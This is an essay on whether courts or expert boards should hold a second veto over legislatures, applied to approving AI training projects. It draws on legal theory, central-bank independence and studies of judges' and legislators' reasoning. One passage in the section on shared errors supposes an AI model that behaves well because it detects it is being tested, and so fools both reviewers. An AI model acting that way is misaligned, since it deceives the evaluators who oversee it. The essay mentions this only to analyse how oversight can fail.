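A second opinion can be useful even if the second doctor is no better than the first. If an operation is dangerous and waiting is not, a patient may sensibly refuse the operation unless both doctors recommend it. Some defenders of judicial review argue similarly that a court need not judge better than the legislature it overrules, because what matters is how well the two institutions decide together. Others defend courts for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their decisions, such as giving citizens a hearing.

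### When one kind of error is worse

Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, accepts for the sake of argument that courts are no better than legislatures at working out what rights people have. He replies to Waldron that passing a law that violates someone's rights may still be a worse error than blocking a harmless law because a court wrongly sees a violation. If it is, a society has a reason to let a law take effect only when both the legislature and the courts find it acceptable.

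His main analogy is the American federal jury, which can convict only if all twelve jurors find the defendant guilty beyond a reasonable doubt. A majority vote on the balance of the evidence would produce more correct verdicts, but it would also convict more innocent people, which most people think is worse than acquitting the guilty.

The argument has four premises, which Fallon guesses are true of most Western democracies but does not try to prove. First, courts notice some violations that legislatures miss, because judges see how a law affects particular people and their training makes them alert to rights as earlier generations understood them. Second, legislatures violate fundamental rights more often by passing laws than by failing to pass them. Third, some rights are important enough to deserve extra protection. Fourth, a country can design judicial review so that it prevents more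 harm than it does by blocking good laws.

Fallon differs on the last premise from Frank Cross, a legal scholar who made a similar case in 2000. Cross thought that "even a wildly incompetent court" would be useful as a backstop. A simple calculation shows why that claim is too strong.

### What a second veto costs

Suppose a country forbids large AI training projects unless the legislature permits them. A reviewing body can block a project the legislature has permitted, but cannot permit one the legislature has refused. One project in ten is dangerous. The legislature and the reviewer each misjudge 20 per cent of the dangerous projects and 20 per cent of the safe ones, and a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

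Out of 1,000 projects, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The legislature alone would permit 20 of the dangerous projects and refuse 180 of the safe ones. The reviewer catches 16 of those 20, so wrongful permissions fall from 20 per cent of dangerous projects to 4 per cent. But it also blocks 144 of the 720 safe projects that the legislature permitted, so wrongful refusals rise from 20 per cent of safe projects to 36 per cent. Total mistakes rise from 200 to 328. Because the reviewer blocks 9 safe projects for every dangerous one it stops, it is still worth having only if a wrongful permission is more than 9 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

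The table repeats the calculation for other reviewers. The last column compares each reviewer with a total ban on such projects.

| Reviewer | Dangerous projects permitted, out of 100 | Safe projects refused, out of 900 | Better than no reviewer if a wrongful permission costs more than | Worse than a total ban if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 180 | – | 36 refusals |
| Errs 10% of the time | 2 | 252 | 4 refusals | 324 refusals |
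| Errs 20% of the time | 4 | 324 | 9 refusals | 144 refusals |
| Errs 30% of the time | 6 | 396 | About 15 refusals | 84 refusals |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 540 | 36 refusals | 36 refusals |
| Blocks everything | 0 | 900 | 36 refusals | – |

The figure of 36 is the ratio of safe to dangerous projects that the legislature lets through, 720 to 20. A reviewer that tosses a coin blocks half of each group, so it blocks 36 safe projects for every dangerous one, as does a reviewer that blocks everything. For a reviewer with error rate e, the threshold is 36 × e/(1 − e).

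A reviewer that decides by coin toss is never the best choice, because having no reviewer is better if a wrongful permission is less than 36 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, and a ban is better if it is more. A reviewer that errs 30 per cent of the time judges worse than the legislature, yet adding it is better than either a ban or no reviewer whenever a wrongful permission is between about 15 and 84 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. A second check therefore needs to be competent, but it need not judge better than the legislature.

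How competent the second reviewer must be depends on how common dangerous projects are. If only one project in a hundred were dangerous, the reviewer that errs 20 per cent of the time would block many more safe projects for each dangerous one it blocked, so its threshold would be 99 instead of 9.

Fallon asks why a country should not create more vetoes if two are good. In the example, the legislature and a reviewer that errs 20 per cent of the time let through 576 safe projects and 4 dangerous ones. Another reviewer with the same error rate would block about 115 of the safe projects and 3 of the dangerous ones, so it would be worth adding only if a wrongful permission did more harm than 36 wrongful refusals. Fallon answers that a society has to strike a balance, and that vetoes are most useful when held by institutions that notice different things.

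The calculation does not determine how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one wrongful permission, because that depends on how one weighs risks against benefits. Someone who expects a dangerous project to kill millions of people might put the figure in the thousands, and on these numbers should prefer a ban to any of the reviewers in the table. Someone who expects most dangerous projects to cause damage the country could repair might put it at 5, and should want a reviewer only if it is more accurate than the legislature. Drafters of a constitution who give a body a veto in effect choose a range for this figure, even if they never discuss it.

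### Shared errors and lost benefits

In the example, the legislature and the reviewer make independent mistakes, but in practice both might rely on the same safety tests, perhaps ones that the developer ran. Suppose the reviewer's error rate is still 20 per cent, but it misses 10 of the 20 dangerous projects that the legislature missed, instead of 4. If its false alarms overlap with the legislature's to the same degree, it blocks 10 dangerous projects and 90 safe ones. The threshold remains 9, but the reviewer prevents less harm. If the two institutions shared all their mistakes, the reviewer would block none of the projects that the legislature approved.

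The overlap makes the reviewer even less useful when it affects only dangerous projects. A model that behaves well because it detects a test could fool both institutions, while their false alarms remain independent. The reviewer would then block 10 dangerous projects and 144 safe ones, and the threshold would rise to about 14. If it missed 16 of the 20 dangerous projects, the threshold would be 36, no better than a coin flip's. A reviewer that runs its own tests with its own staff could therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that reads the same reports as the legislature. This is why Fallon's premise that courts notice different things matters so much.

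Wrongful refusals also have victims, such as patients who would have benefited from a medical model. This is a problem for Fallon's argument, because he says it does not apply when protecting one person's fundamental right means under-protecting another's. His examples include laws against hate speech, which may protect vulnerable minorities' equality but restrict free expression. If both sides have a plausible claim, he sees no reason to prefer the court's mistakes to the legislature's. He tentatively suggests that a court should first check for such a conflict and, if it finds one, either leave the matter alone or let the legislature override its decision.

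If patients have a right to a treatment that only a new model can provide, and other people have a right not to face the danger the model creates, the case for a second veto fails on Fallon's terms. A defender could compare the size of the harms instead, as the calculation does. But the defence would then depend on how much harm a wrongful permission does, which is disputed, rather than on the widely shared belief that governments should avoid violating rights.

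Fallon's premise about legislation also does not fit AI well. Like Waldron, he admits that courts have sometimes blocked laws that protected people, as when the US Supreme Court held in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) that Congress could not ban slavery in the federal territories. With AI, the danger comes mainly from developers, so a legislature may do more harm by leaving them alone than by regulating them. Cancelling a safety law exposes the public to danger, while cancelling a law that permits a project protects the public only if the project would be illegal without that law.

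The argument can therefore support a power to block projects, but not a general power to strike down laws about AI. Fallon sees no basis for a court to intervene when a legislature protects one group's rights without threatening anyone else's. He also thinks that a healthy democracy should make judicial decisions only mildly difficult to overturn. For an AI body, that might mean letting the legislature lift a block by a somewhat larger majority than usual.

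### Hutchinson's objections

Hutchinson (2008), in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*, denies that anyone can count errors about rights in the way Fallon's argument requires. Saying that two vetoes produce a morally better pattern of decisions requires a standard independent of procedure, and Hutchinson thinks none exists for rights. In his view, people in a democracy settle what rights they have by arguing and deciding together, so institutions can be compared only by how democratic their procedures are, and judicial review does badly on that measure.

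This objection is weak against an AI reviewer's factual findings, because evaluators can discover when those findings are wrong. It is much stronger against a reviewer that decides how many medicines it is worth losing to prevent one disaster. If Hutchinson is right, the public can participate more or less in that decision, but no answer is more correct than another.

Hutchinson nevertheless likes the idea of several veto points because he distrusts concentrated power. He objects to giving one to judges, who he thinks are as elitist as the legislatures they check. He would presumably object to a board of AI scientists for the same reason. He would prefer a more representative second institution that involves citizens directly and includes non-lawyers. Randomly selected citizens could hold the veto, but the calculation applies to them too. If they could tell dangerous projects from safe ones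 no better than chance, their veto would not be worth having, however representative they were.

### Protecting citizens as equals

Some theorists defend a court's veto without appealing to error rates. Christiano bases the authority of democracy on public equality, the idea that a society should treat its members as equals in a way they can see. Democracy does this by giving everyone an equal say. But a legislature that takes away some citizens' votes or basic liberties undermines the reason for obeying it, so its authority does not extend to such laws. Its authority also weakens if the same minority is outvoted every time, or if the legislature leaves some people without a basic minimum. A court that blocks a law disenfranchising a minority therefore takes away no authority that the legislature had.

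The political theorist Corey Brettschneider reaches a similar conclusion through what he calls the value theory of democracy. On this theory, democracy consists of a way of voting and certain values, including citizens' political autonomy, equal regard for their interests, and a willingness to give each other reasons they could accept. A law can violate these values even though everyone was free to vote on it, and striking it down may then be the more democratic outcome. But Brettschneider thinks that overriding a vote always involves some loss. He denies that the legislature's authority disappears when it violates equality, and worries that Christiano's account would let courts promote controversial moral views.

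If Christiano is right, a court that correctly finds such a violation has nothing to weigh against blocking the law. If Brettschneider is right, the court should ask whether the violation is serious enough to justify the democratic loss, and whether a milder remedy would be enough. Either way, the court must be able to recognise a violation, which is easy when a law takes away a group's votes but harder when a law has unequal effects that its supporters defend in good faith.

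This ground gives little support to an AI body that blocks projects because they are dangerous. It would apply to a law that let a government use AI to identify opposition voters and remove them from the electoral register, but an ordinary constitutional court could strike that law down.

The argument comes closer to the usual worries about frontier AI if a project could help a small group seize power and end democratic government. A legislature that permitted such a project would put everyone's political equality at risk. But the law itself would leave everyone's vote intact, so a reviewer could object only by relying on a forecast, and the accuracy of that forecast would matter again.

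### Letting citizens contest laws

Hickey's *The Republican Core of the Case for Judicial Review* builds on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory, in which people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. Under Pettit's "tough luck test", citizens who lose a vote might accept the result as bad luck, because the legislature considered what mattered to them, or they might have reason to see the law as a hostile imposition. German Jews had every reason to see the anti-Semitic laws of the 1930s as hostile.

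Hickey thinks that judicial review helps laws pass this test because it begins when someone burdened by a law brings a case. The government then has to justify the law in public, as it applies to that person. Judges only have to guard against extremely bad policies, not find the best one, and their success depends more on this process than on their wisdom.

His example, which he takes from the legal scholar Mattias Kumm, is *Lustig-Prean v United Kingdom*, a case about Britain's ban on gay people serving in the armed forces. The government could not openly rely on prejudice, so it defended the ban as necessary for morale and operational effectiveness. It then had to show that these aims required a complete ban, and it could not.

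The European Court of Human Rights decided the case in 1999 but had no power to cancel the ban. Britain had a treaty obligation to comply with the judgment and changed the policy itself. The example therefore shows the value of making a government answer a complaint, but not the value of letting judges strike down statutes. Hickey does think that a court's power to coerce makes it more effective than a human rights commission, which can usually only recommend.

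Lafont explains that a legislature cannot provide the same thing because legislators and voters have limited time and no duty to answer every complaint they find implausible. The less popular a view is, the less attention it gets. A court has to examine a complaint and give reasons even if it rejects the complaint. This guarantees the person complaining a minimum ability to start a public argument about their rights, but it is not an additional vote, since it gives them no power to decide the case. Even if they lose, they learn the court's reasoning and can look for evidence against it.

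Waldron has suggested that an attorney general could instead check bills for possible violations. Lafont replies that some violations become visible only when officials apply the law, and perhaps only to the people it affects. She leaves open whether courts need the power to strike laws down or only to declare them incompatible with rights.

Critics doubt that powerful courts work as Lafont hopes. Cannilla and Suteu (2023), in *El control de constitucionalidad desde la democracia deliberativa*, argue that the US Supreme Court's case law does not support her account. One difficulty is that the Court hears only about 1 per cent of the cases people ask it to take and usually gives no reasons for refusing the rest, although lower courts will often have ruled on them. Giuffré objects that when a court's decisions are hard to revise, citizens end up deferring to it blindly, which is what Lafont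 wants to avoid.

The argument from contestation carries over to AI, but it supports a procedure more than a powerful board. People who would live with the danger could have a right to challenge a permit, see the government's reasons and get an answer. Courts normally hear a complaint after a law has begun to affect someone, but this hearing would have to come before the permit took effect. Citizens would also need to know enough to object. If the important test results were secret, an advocate with security clearance might have to see them on the citizens' behalf.

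### Whether a hearing needs good judges

The legal philosopher Alon Harel goes further in *Why Law Matters* (2014), arguing that people have a right to a hearing whatever its effect on the quality of decisions. When someone claims that a law violates their rights, the state must hear their grievance, give them a justification that responds to it, and be willing to reconsider. Harel thinks this is part of treating people with respect. On his account, the hearing need not be in a court, and even a legislature could provide it if it followed the right procedure.

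Estlund (2015), in *Comments on Alon Harel, Why Law Matters*, suspects that this account contains a hidden claim about good judgement. He imagines someone who says that everyone has a right to screening, medicine and hospital care, but for reasons unconnected with health. It would be a strange coincidence if those reasons called for exactly the treatment that makes people healthy. Harel's hearing likewise has the features one would choose to reach correct decisions.

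Estlund tests this by removing the concern for correctness. If respect only required the state to let people speak and then give them a justification, clerks could listen politely and read out a prewritten text. If it also required a new decision, the state could make that decision by tossing a coin. Harel would not accept either as a hearing. Respect for the person complaining also doesn't explain why judges and outside groups may raise arguments that this person never thought of. They do so because it makes a correct decision more likely.

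Estlund therefore prefers a mixed justification, like the one he gives for jury trials. Courts use juries partly because juries are good at finding out who committed a crime, but other values limit the search for truth, which is why courts may exclude evidence the police obtained illegally. A jury's verdict can be legitimate even when it is wrong. Estlund accepts that on this view, the case for judicial review fails if there is no good reason to think that review improves decisions. *Democracy and Judicial Review* takes a position between his and Harel's. It defends judicial review as an expression of citizens' authority over those who govern them, and holds that judges need some threshold of competence but no special wisdom.

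Valentini, in *On the Value of Constitutions and Judicial Review*, asks which complaints deserve a hearing. Harel says that a shrug may be enough of an answer to a man who objects that the law against murder violates his rights, but Valentini points out that a shrug doesn't give him a hearing. She argues that a hearing has value in itself only where people disagree reasonably and "thickly", meaning that they disagree even about what would make a claim true. A disagreement about whether a friend is two metres tall is "thin", because everyone knows that a measuring rod would settle it. A disagreement about whether everyone has a right to a basic income is thick, because some people would settle it by asking what maximises welfare, and others by consulting a sacred text or the history of property.

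What a model can do is largely a thin question, so people who fear the model have good reason to want the most accurate procedure for answering it. A respectful hearing before incompetent examiners would do them little good. How much danger is acceptable is a thick question, and a hearing on it has value in itself, but AI scientists have no special claim to conduct that hearing.

### Keeping a promise

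A government may also give power to an independent body because it does not trust itself to keep a promise. Central banks are the standard example. Suppose a government promises to keep inflation at 2 per cent. Once workers and employers have agreed wages on that basis, the government can create jobs for a while by cutting interest rates and letting prices rise by 5 per cent, and it may be tempted to do so before an election. But workers and employers who expect this will agree wage rises to match, and the country then gets 5 per cent inflation and no extra jobs.

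The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 1977. In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. The banker does not have to understand the economy better than ministers do, because the banker's different priorities and secure position make the promise credible. When the British government announced in May 1997 that the Bank of England would set interest rates, the inflation rate implied by bond prices fell promptly, before the Bank had shown how well it would use the power.

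Commitment does not guarantee good decisions. British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, against a target of 2 per cent. Energy prices caused much of the rise, but critics also blamed the Bank of England for raising interest rates too late.

Legislatures face a similar temptation with AI. Suppose one promises to forbid any model that exceeds a certain level of risk. If a developer then spends billions on a model that turns out to exceed it, the legislature may well make an exception. If developers expect that, they have less reason to spend money on reducing the risk. A body that cannot make exceptions might change developers' behaviour even if it knows no more about AI than the legislature's own advisers.

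Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes conditions for handing power to an unelected body in *Unelected Power* (2018). The table applies the main conditions to a body that can block AI projects.

| Tucker's condition | Central bank | AI body |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can set a clear goal | Usually low inflation, often with a numerical target | No agreed level of acceptable risk |
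| The public's preferences are fairly settled | Broad support for stable prices | Wide concern about AI, but no settled view of what to give up for safety |
| Politicians would struggle to keep the promise themselves | Yes, especially before elections | Probably, when a valuable model exceeds the limit |
| The body's tools are likely to work | Interest rates affect inflation, though slowly | Tests can miss dangers, and a national ban does not bind foreign developers |
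| Outside experts can check its work | Many economists in universities and finance | Some, but many work for developers or lack access to their models |
| It makes no major choices about values or about who gains and loses | Partly, since interest rates affect savers and borrowers differently | Hard to satisfy, since a block could decide which companies or countries lead |

An AI body clearly shares the commitment problem with central banks, but it meets most of the other conditions less well. It would meet them better if the legislature first set a limit on risk and confined the body to narrow dangers that evaluators can test for, such as AI systems helping people make pathogens.

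Tucker's conditions also concern power that a legislature delegates and can take back. Parliament could end the Bank of England's control of interest rates by ordinary law, and Congress could do the same to the Federal Reserve. The European Central Bank has stronger protection because its independence rests on treaties that the EU's member states can change only unanimously. But it too cannot cancel a national statute. Because repealing a statute takes time and attracts attention, a legislature can make a promise more credible by delegating power, without creating a body that overrides its laws.

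A central bank also has to answer for inflation figures that appear every month, so the public can see within a few years whether it is keeping its promise. An AI body would rarely face such a test. If it blocked several projects and no catastrophe followed, people could not easily tell whether it had prevented one or had only stopped safe projects.

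## What studies of judges and legislators show

Dworkin believed that judges are more likely than legislators to reach sound conclusions about rights, and Waldron denied it. Both argued mainly from examples and from how the two institutions work. Other researchers have given short decision problems to hundreds of sitting judges and elected politicians. They have rarely given both groups the same problems but have often tested members of the public too, which allows a rough comparison between judges and politicians.

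### Judges' values and their rulings

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, tested whether political values change how judges read a statute. They asked 253 American state judges, 800 members of the public, more than 200 lawyers and at least 250 law students to rule on two invented cases.

In one case, a group had left 400 large water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, and participants had to decide whether this broke a law against depositing junk or debris there. Half read that the group were aid workers leaving water for people who crossed the border illegally, and the rest read that they were construction workers building a fence to keep such people out. In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre that either told women about abortion services or counselled them on alternatives. The legal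 question was whether the officer had to know that the leak was illegal. Neither question depended on who the group or the centre was, so if that detail changed people's answers, their values were probably influencing them.

Verdicts from members of the public often depended on their values and on who was accused. Of those who favoured social hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77 per cent ruled against the aid workers but only 41 per cent against the fence builders. Of those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, 52 per cent ruled against the aid workers and 74 per cent against the fence builders. Across both cases, members of the public were about 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that verdict suited their values.

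The same estimate for judges was minus 5 points, with a margin of error of 12, so judges showed no sign of this bias. Lawyers did about as well, and law students fell between lawyers and the public. The study could not rule out a slight bias among judges. The results fitted a bias of zero 20 times better than a bias of 10 points, but less than three times better than a bias of 5 points.

The judges did no better than anyone else on questions outside the law. When Kahan and colleagues asked participants to rate the dangers of things like global warming and legal marijuana, the judges split along the same lines as the public. A court that had to estimate an AI model's danger for itself would be making the same kind of judgment. Kahan and colleagues think that scientists' training may similarly protect them from such splits within their own field, but they tested no scientists.

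Even on legal questions, the experiment provides little evidence about overriding legislatures, because both cases concerned the wording of ordinary statutes. Kahan and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci, in which judges set their politics aside when deciding whether to admit evidence about the death penalty. But when the same judges decided whether the death penalty was constitutional, their answers tended to follow their political values. Kahan and colleagues do not call this bias, because they think the constitutional question requires a value judgement. If they are right, judges can act professionally and still divide politically on the questions that lead courts to strike down laws.

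Agreement among judges also does not show that they are right. Both statutes were ambiguous, and the judges may have agreed because they had learned the same legal habits. A 2016 experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn suggests that irrelevant details can sway judges. In it, 32 US federal judges spent up to an hour on a war-crimes appeal. Their rulings depended strongly on whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, while a relevant precedent had little effect.

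### Judges and common errors

In *Judging by Heuristic*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2002) looked for mistakes that have nothing to do with politics. They used a questionnaire to test 167 federal magistrate judges at a conference for five well-known errors. *Inside the Judicial Mind*, their longer account of the study, reports that all five affected the judges.

One study tested judges for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The judges read about a badly injured plaintiff and decided how much compensation to award. Some first had to rule on a baseless request to dismiss the case because the damages did not exceed $75,000, the threshold for a federal court. Those judges awarded about $880,000 on average, compared with about $1.25 million among the others.

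Another problem tested whether judges could reason about rare events. A barrel breaks loose at a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers there carelessly secure one barrel in a thousand. A carelessly secured barrel has a 90 per cent chance of breaking loose, and a properly secured one has a 1 per cent chance. The judges had to estimate how likely it was that the workers had been careless with this barrel. Out of 100,000 barrels, 100 are carelessly secured and 90 of those break loose, as do about 999 of the other 99,900. The workers were therefore careless with only 90 of the 1,089 barrels that break loose, or about 8 per cent. About 40 per cent of the judges chose the correct range, from 0 to 25 per cent, but about as many chose the range from 76 to 100 per cent. A body reviewing AI projects would have to do the same kind of calculation whenever a fairly accurate test warned of a rare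 danger.

Judges were somewhat less prone than laypeople to this error and to framing effects, in which rewording the same options changes people's choices. They also tend to think more carefully than most people. Kahan and colleagues report that 250 state judges averaged 1.23 correct answers on a test of three questions with tempting wrong answers, compared with about 0.65 for the general population. But careful thinking does not eliminate political bias. In earlier studies they cite, the members of the public who scored highest on such tests were the most divided along political lines.

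### Legislators and common errors

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave similar problems to sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They tested 154 legislators on framing in a first round and up to 382 on three other problems in a second. The table gives the main results from the study's supporting materials.

| Problem | Legislators | Citizens |
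|---|---|---|
| Chose the riskier option when the problem described gains | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the riskier option when it described the same outcomes as losses | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend a loan programme that had lost money | 84% | 71% |
| Chose whichever economic plan was presented as current policy | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum for which they would wait two years instead of taking $10 million in six months | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

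The framing problem was a version of a famous one in which a disease will kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Most people choose the first, but when the same programmes are described by how many people will die, most choose the second. The wording changed legislators' answers about as much as citizens' (39 points and 35 points). Sheffer and Loewen, in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, also found framing effects among 440 local politicians in the United States.

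Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are at least as prone to these errors as other people. The loan problem is their clearest evidence, but its meaning is debatable. Legislators were asked whether to put another $100 million into a programme that had failed to recover all of its first $500 million. People often make the mistake of spending more to rescue a failed investment, but officials predicted that the extra money would come back along with the missing sum, so a legislator who believed them had a good reason to vote yes. The legislators' higher figure may partly reflect more trust in officials. The gap on current policy is too small to mean much.

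The waiting problem bears on the claim that politicians think only about the next election. The money was for a community centre, and legislators were about as willing as citizens to wait for a better one. Reminding them of an election made no clear difference. Legislators were also less likely to give inconsistent answers, such as agreeing to wait for a smaller sum but not for a larger one (30 per cent did, compared with about half of the citizens). They may still think short-term in office, where choosing to wait can lose them votes.

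### Evidence that politicians dislike

Danish researchers tested whether politicians can correctly interpret evidence that contradicts their views. They showed 889 city councillors the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users for two providers of care for the elderly and asked which provider had performed better. The councillors had to work out the satisfaction rates themselves, which were 83 per cent for one provider and about 75 per cent for the other. When the researchers called the providers A and B, the councillors' politics did not affect their answers. In other versions, one provider was public and the other private, a distinction that divides Danish parties.

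Councillors had a 92 per cent chance of answering correctly when the figures strongly supported their views, and a 57 per cent chance when the figures strongly contradicted them. For the public, the chances were 83 and 32 per cent, but the difference between the two groups in how much their views affected their answers was not statistically significant.

The researchers also told some participants that they would have to justify their answers. This made citizens rely less on their prior views but councillors rely on them more. That is a problem for Nino, who expects democratic debate to improve decisions partly because people must justify their proposals. Politicians may treat a request for reasons as a call to defend their side, since voters expect them to be consistent. Still, legislators in a debate face opponents who can point out their mistakes, and a councillor explaining an answer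 to a researcher does not.

More evidence did not help either. In a related survey of 954 councillors, their prior views had more influence when the researchers gave them additional figures that all supported the same conclusion. But in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the research team, say they believe few Danish politicians could stay credible if they denied unambiguous evidence for years. A legislature might therefore accept expert advice on AI eventually, but perhaps not before it has to decide whether to allow a particular training run.

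Comparing these results with those of Kahan and colleagues does not show that judges are less biased than politicians, because the judges were interpreting statutes, which is their job, while the councillors were calculating percentages. The judges were as divided as the public on subjects such as climate change, so they might have done no better than the councillors if they had been given a table of figures that contradicted their views.

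The political scientist Curtis Bram studied politicians' motives rather than their reasoning. In five experiments, local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. Committed ideologues and politicians from highly competitive districts were among the most willing. The results suggest that legislators cannot be trusted to set election rules fairly, which supports giving an independent body some control over those rules. However, the body's advantage would be its members' motives, and the experiments do not show that they would understand elections any better.

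### Elites and everyone else

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, collected studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on a political elite, such as politicians, civil servants or military officers. According to Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, he found 162 comparisons in 26 studies. After he corrected for the number of tests, the two groups responded differently in only 19 comparisons, or about 12 per cent.

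Guntermann and Lenz rechecked this result after excluding 23 comparisons they thought did not belong, such as those not about politics, and combining similar ones. The share with a significant difference rose to 23 per cent, so elites and the public still looked alike most of the time. But many of the experiments had no clear effect on either group, and two groups that don't react to a change in wording will look the same even if they reason very differently. In the 30 cases where the elite clearly reacted, its reaction differed from the public's 19 times.

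Kertzer also compared the foreign-policy opinions of American elites and the public between 1975 and 2018, and found them much more alike after he adjusted for demographic differences between the groups. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that many gaps in attitudes reflect "basic compositional differences" and not expertise. The post also suggests that elites argue from the biases of their class. Kertzer's result does not prove that, because people can share a background and also know more. But it does mean that an expert board's disagreement with a legislature is not, by itself, evidence that the board knows more, since the board might simply contain more people from the same few universities.

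### From individuals to institutions

All these experiments tested people one at a time, but courts and legislatures decide as groups. Suppose a council has 31 members who vote independently. In the Danish figures, people have a 92 per cent chance of reading the evidence correctly when they like what it shows, and a 57 per cent chance when they dislike it. If 15 members like what the evidence shows and 16 dislike it, the majority will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. If all 31 dislike it, the majority will be right only about 78 per cent of the time. A council of biased people can therefore be very reliable if they come from opposing parties.

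Studies of individuals cannot show how often an institution gets things wrong. For example, judges on a panel may correct one colleague's arithmetic, but an irrelevant number that all of them have read can bias all their estimates in the same direction.

In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), the legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg compared the rights in constitutions around the world with how governments behaved. Countries whose constitutions protected free speech or banned torture did not reliably respect those rights more than other countries did. The results were better for rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the rights to form trade unions, political parties and religious groups. Chilton and Versteeg think this is because organisations can mobilise and go to court when a government violates their rights. Even then, they describe constitutional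 rights as speed bumps that slow a repressive government down.

In a 2018 article, Chilton and Versteeg also found little evidence that independent courts with the power of judicial review make constitutional rights more effective. Such comparisons are rough, because countries do not adopt constitutions at random and a court may deter violations that would otherwise have occurred. The comparisons also can't show how well judges reason, because a government can ignore a wise judgment. If Chilton and Versteeg's explanation carries over to AI, a review body might serve developers, who are few and well organised, better than the scattered public that their models put at risk.

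### Factual errors in Supreme Court opinions

Courts also make factual mistakes in their written opinions. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the US Supreme Court suspended a federal plan to reduce air pollution that drifts across state lines. The plan limited nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, but Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion referred five times to nitrous oxide, which is laughing gas. The Court later issued a corrected version.

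The mistake was embarrassing but probably did not affect the decision, which depended on whether the Environmental Protection Agency had adequately explained its plan. The Court was also reviewing an agency, not a legislature. Still, the case shows that nine justices and their clerks can all miss an error that a chemist would notice at once.

In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica checked 24 recent Supreme Court decisions that relied on general facts about the world, and found false or unsupported claims in seven. One was *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), in which the Court struck down a central part of the Voting Rights Act, a federal law against racial discrimination in elections. Chief Justice John Roberts included a table in his opinion suggesting that Black people in Georgia were slightly more likely than white people to be registered to vote. But the table counted Hispanic people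 as white, and many of them could not register because they were not citizens. Among non-Hispanic people, white people had the higher registration rate.

Roberts had compiled the table from congressional reports, so the Court overruled Congress while repeating its mistake. Congress had renewed the law by large majorities with the same error in its reports, which suggests that a wrong number can do more harm in one institution than in another. ProPublica's sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, and nobody has checked a matching sample of congressional reports.

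Courts are also weak at establishing general facts. A trial lets each side question the other's witnesses, but appeal judges often use information from outside the trial record. The legal scholar Allison Orr Larsen showed in 2014 that US Supreme Court justices regularly take factual claims from briefs by outside groups, which no trial court has tested. An AI review body with its own technical staff could avoid some of the resulting mistakes.

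### The German climate decision

A March 2021 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court shows what a court can do when it reviews a law about a scientific risk. In December 2019, parliament had passed a Climate Change Act that required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030. The Act set yearly limits until 2030 but included little detail about the years after. A group of mostly young people complained that this violated their rights.

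The Court agreed with them in part. Almost everything people do causes some emissions, so if Germany emitted too much before 2030, it would later have to restrict people's freedom drastically. The Court held that parliament had to spread this burden more fairly over time and plan further ahead. It left the existing limits in force and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to add rules for the period after 2030.

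To judge how severe the later restrictions might be, the Court needed a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that Germany could still emit. It used one from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, a panel of professors that advises the government. The panel had calculated Germany's share of global estimates by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, based on population. Germany's budget was 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards for a 67 per cent chance of keeping global warming to 1.75°C. On that estimate, the Act would leave less than one billion tonnes after 2030, or under a year and a half of emissions at the 2019 rate.

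The Court did not claim to know more about the climate than parliament. It took the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C from parliament's own Act, which had adopted it from the Paris Agreement. It stressed that the carbon budget was uncertain, and so refused to find the 55 per cent target too weak. It used the budget only to conclude that Germany needed a plan for the years after 2030, which would have been true under a wide range of estimates. The judges had one advantage over the legislators of 2019, because the advisory panel published its figure five months after the Act passed, but parliament could have read the same report and amended the law.

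The budget also depended on choices that climate science alone could not settle. Germany's figure would have been different if the global total had been shared differently between countries, or if the calculation had required better odds than 67 per cent. A court reviewing an AI law could follow the German example if all credible estimates of the danger supported the same conclusion. If the result depended on which estimate the court used, it would have to make the kind of choice that the German judges left to parliament.

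Parliament responded within three months and went further than the Court had required. It raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. It is hard to say how much the Court influenced these changes, because a national election was due that September and climate change was a leading issue. In 2024 a later parliament abolished the binding yearly targets for individual sectors such as transport, which required only an ordinary law.

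## What is known about the judgement of AI experts

The German judges took their carbon budget from a panel of professors. An AI oversight body would likewise get its estimates of danger from AI experts, or have them as members. AI experts have a good record of judging what current models can do, but a much weaker record of predicting how fast AI will advance.

### Present facts

In November 2026 a group of cryptographers had to answer about as clear a question as an expert body is likely to face. An unreleased Claude model had found a new way to attack lattice cryptography, a family of codes that governments are adopting because future quantum computers could break the older ones. Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November, and two weeks later they published the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*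 (2026). Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the group as a new panel of 21 experts.

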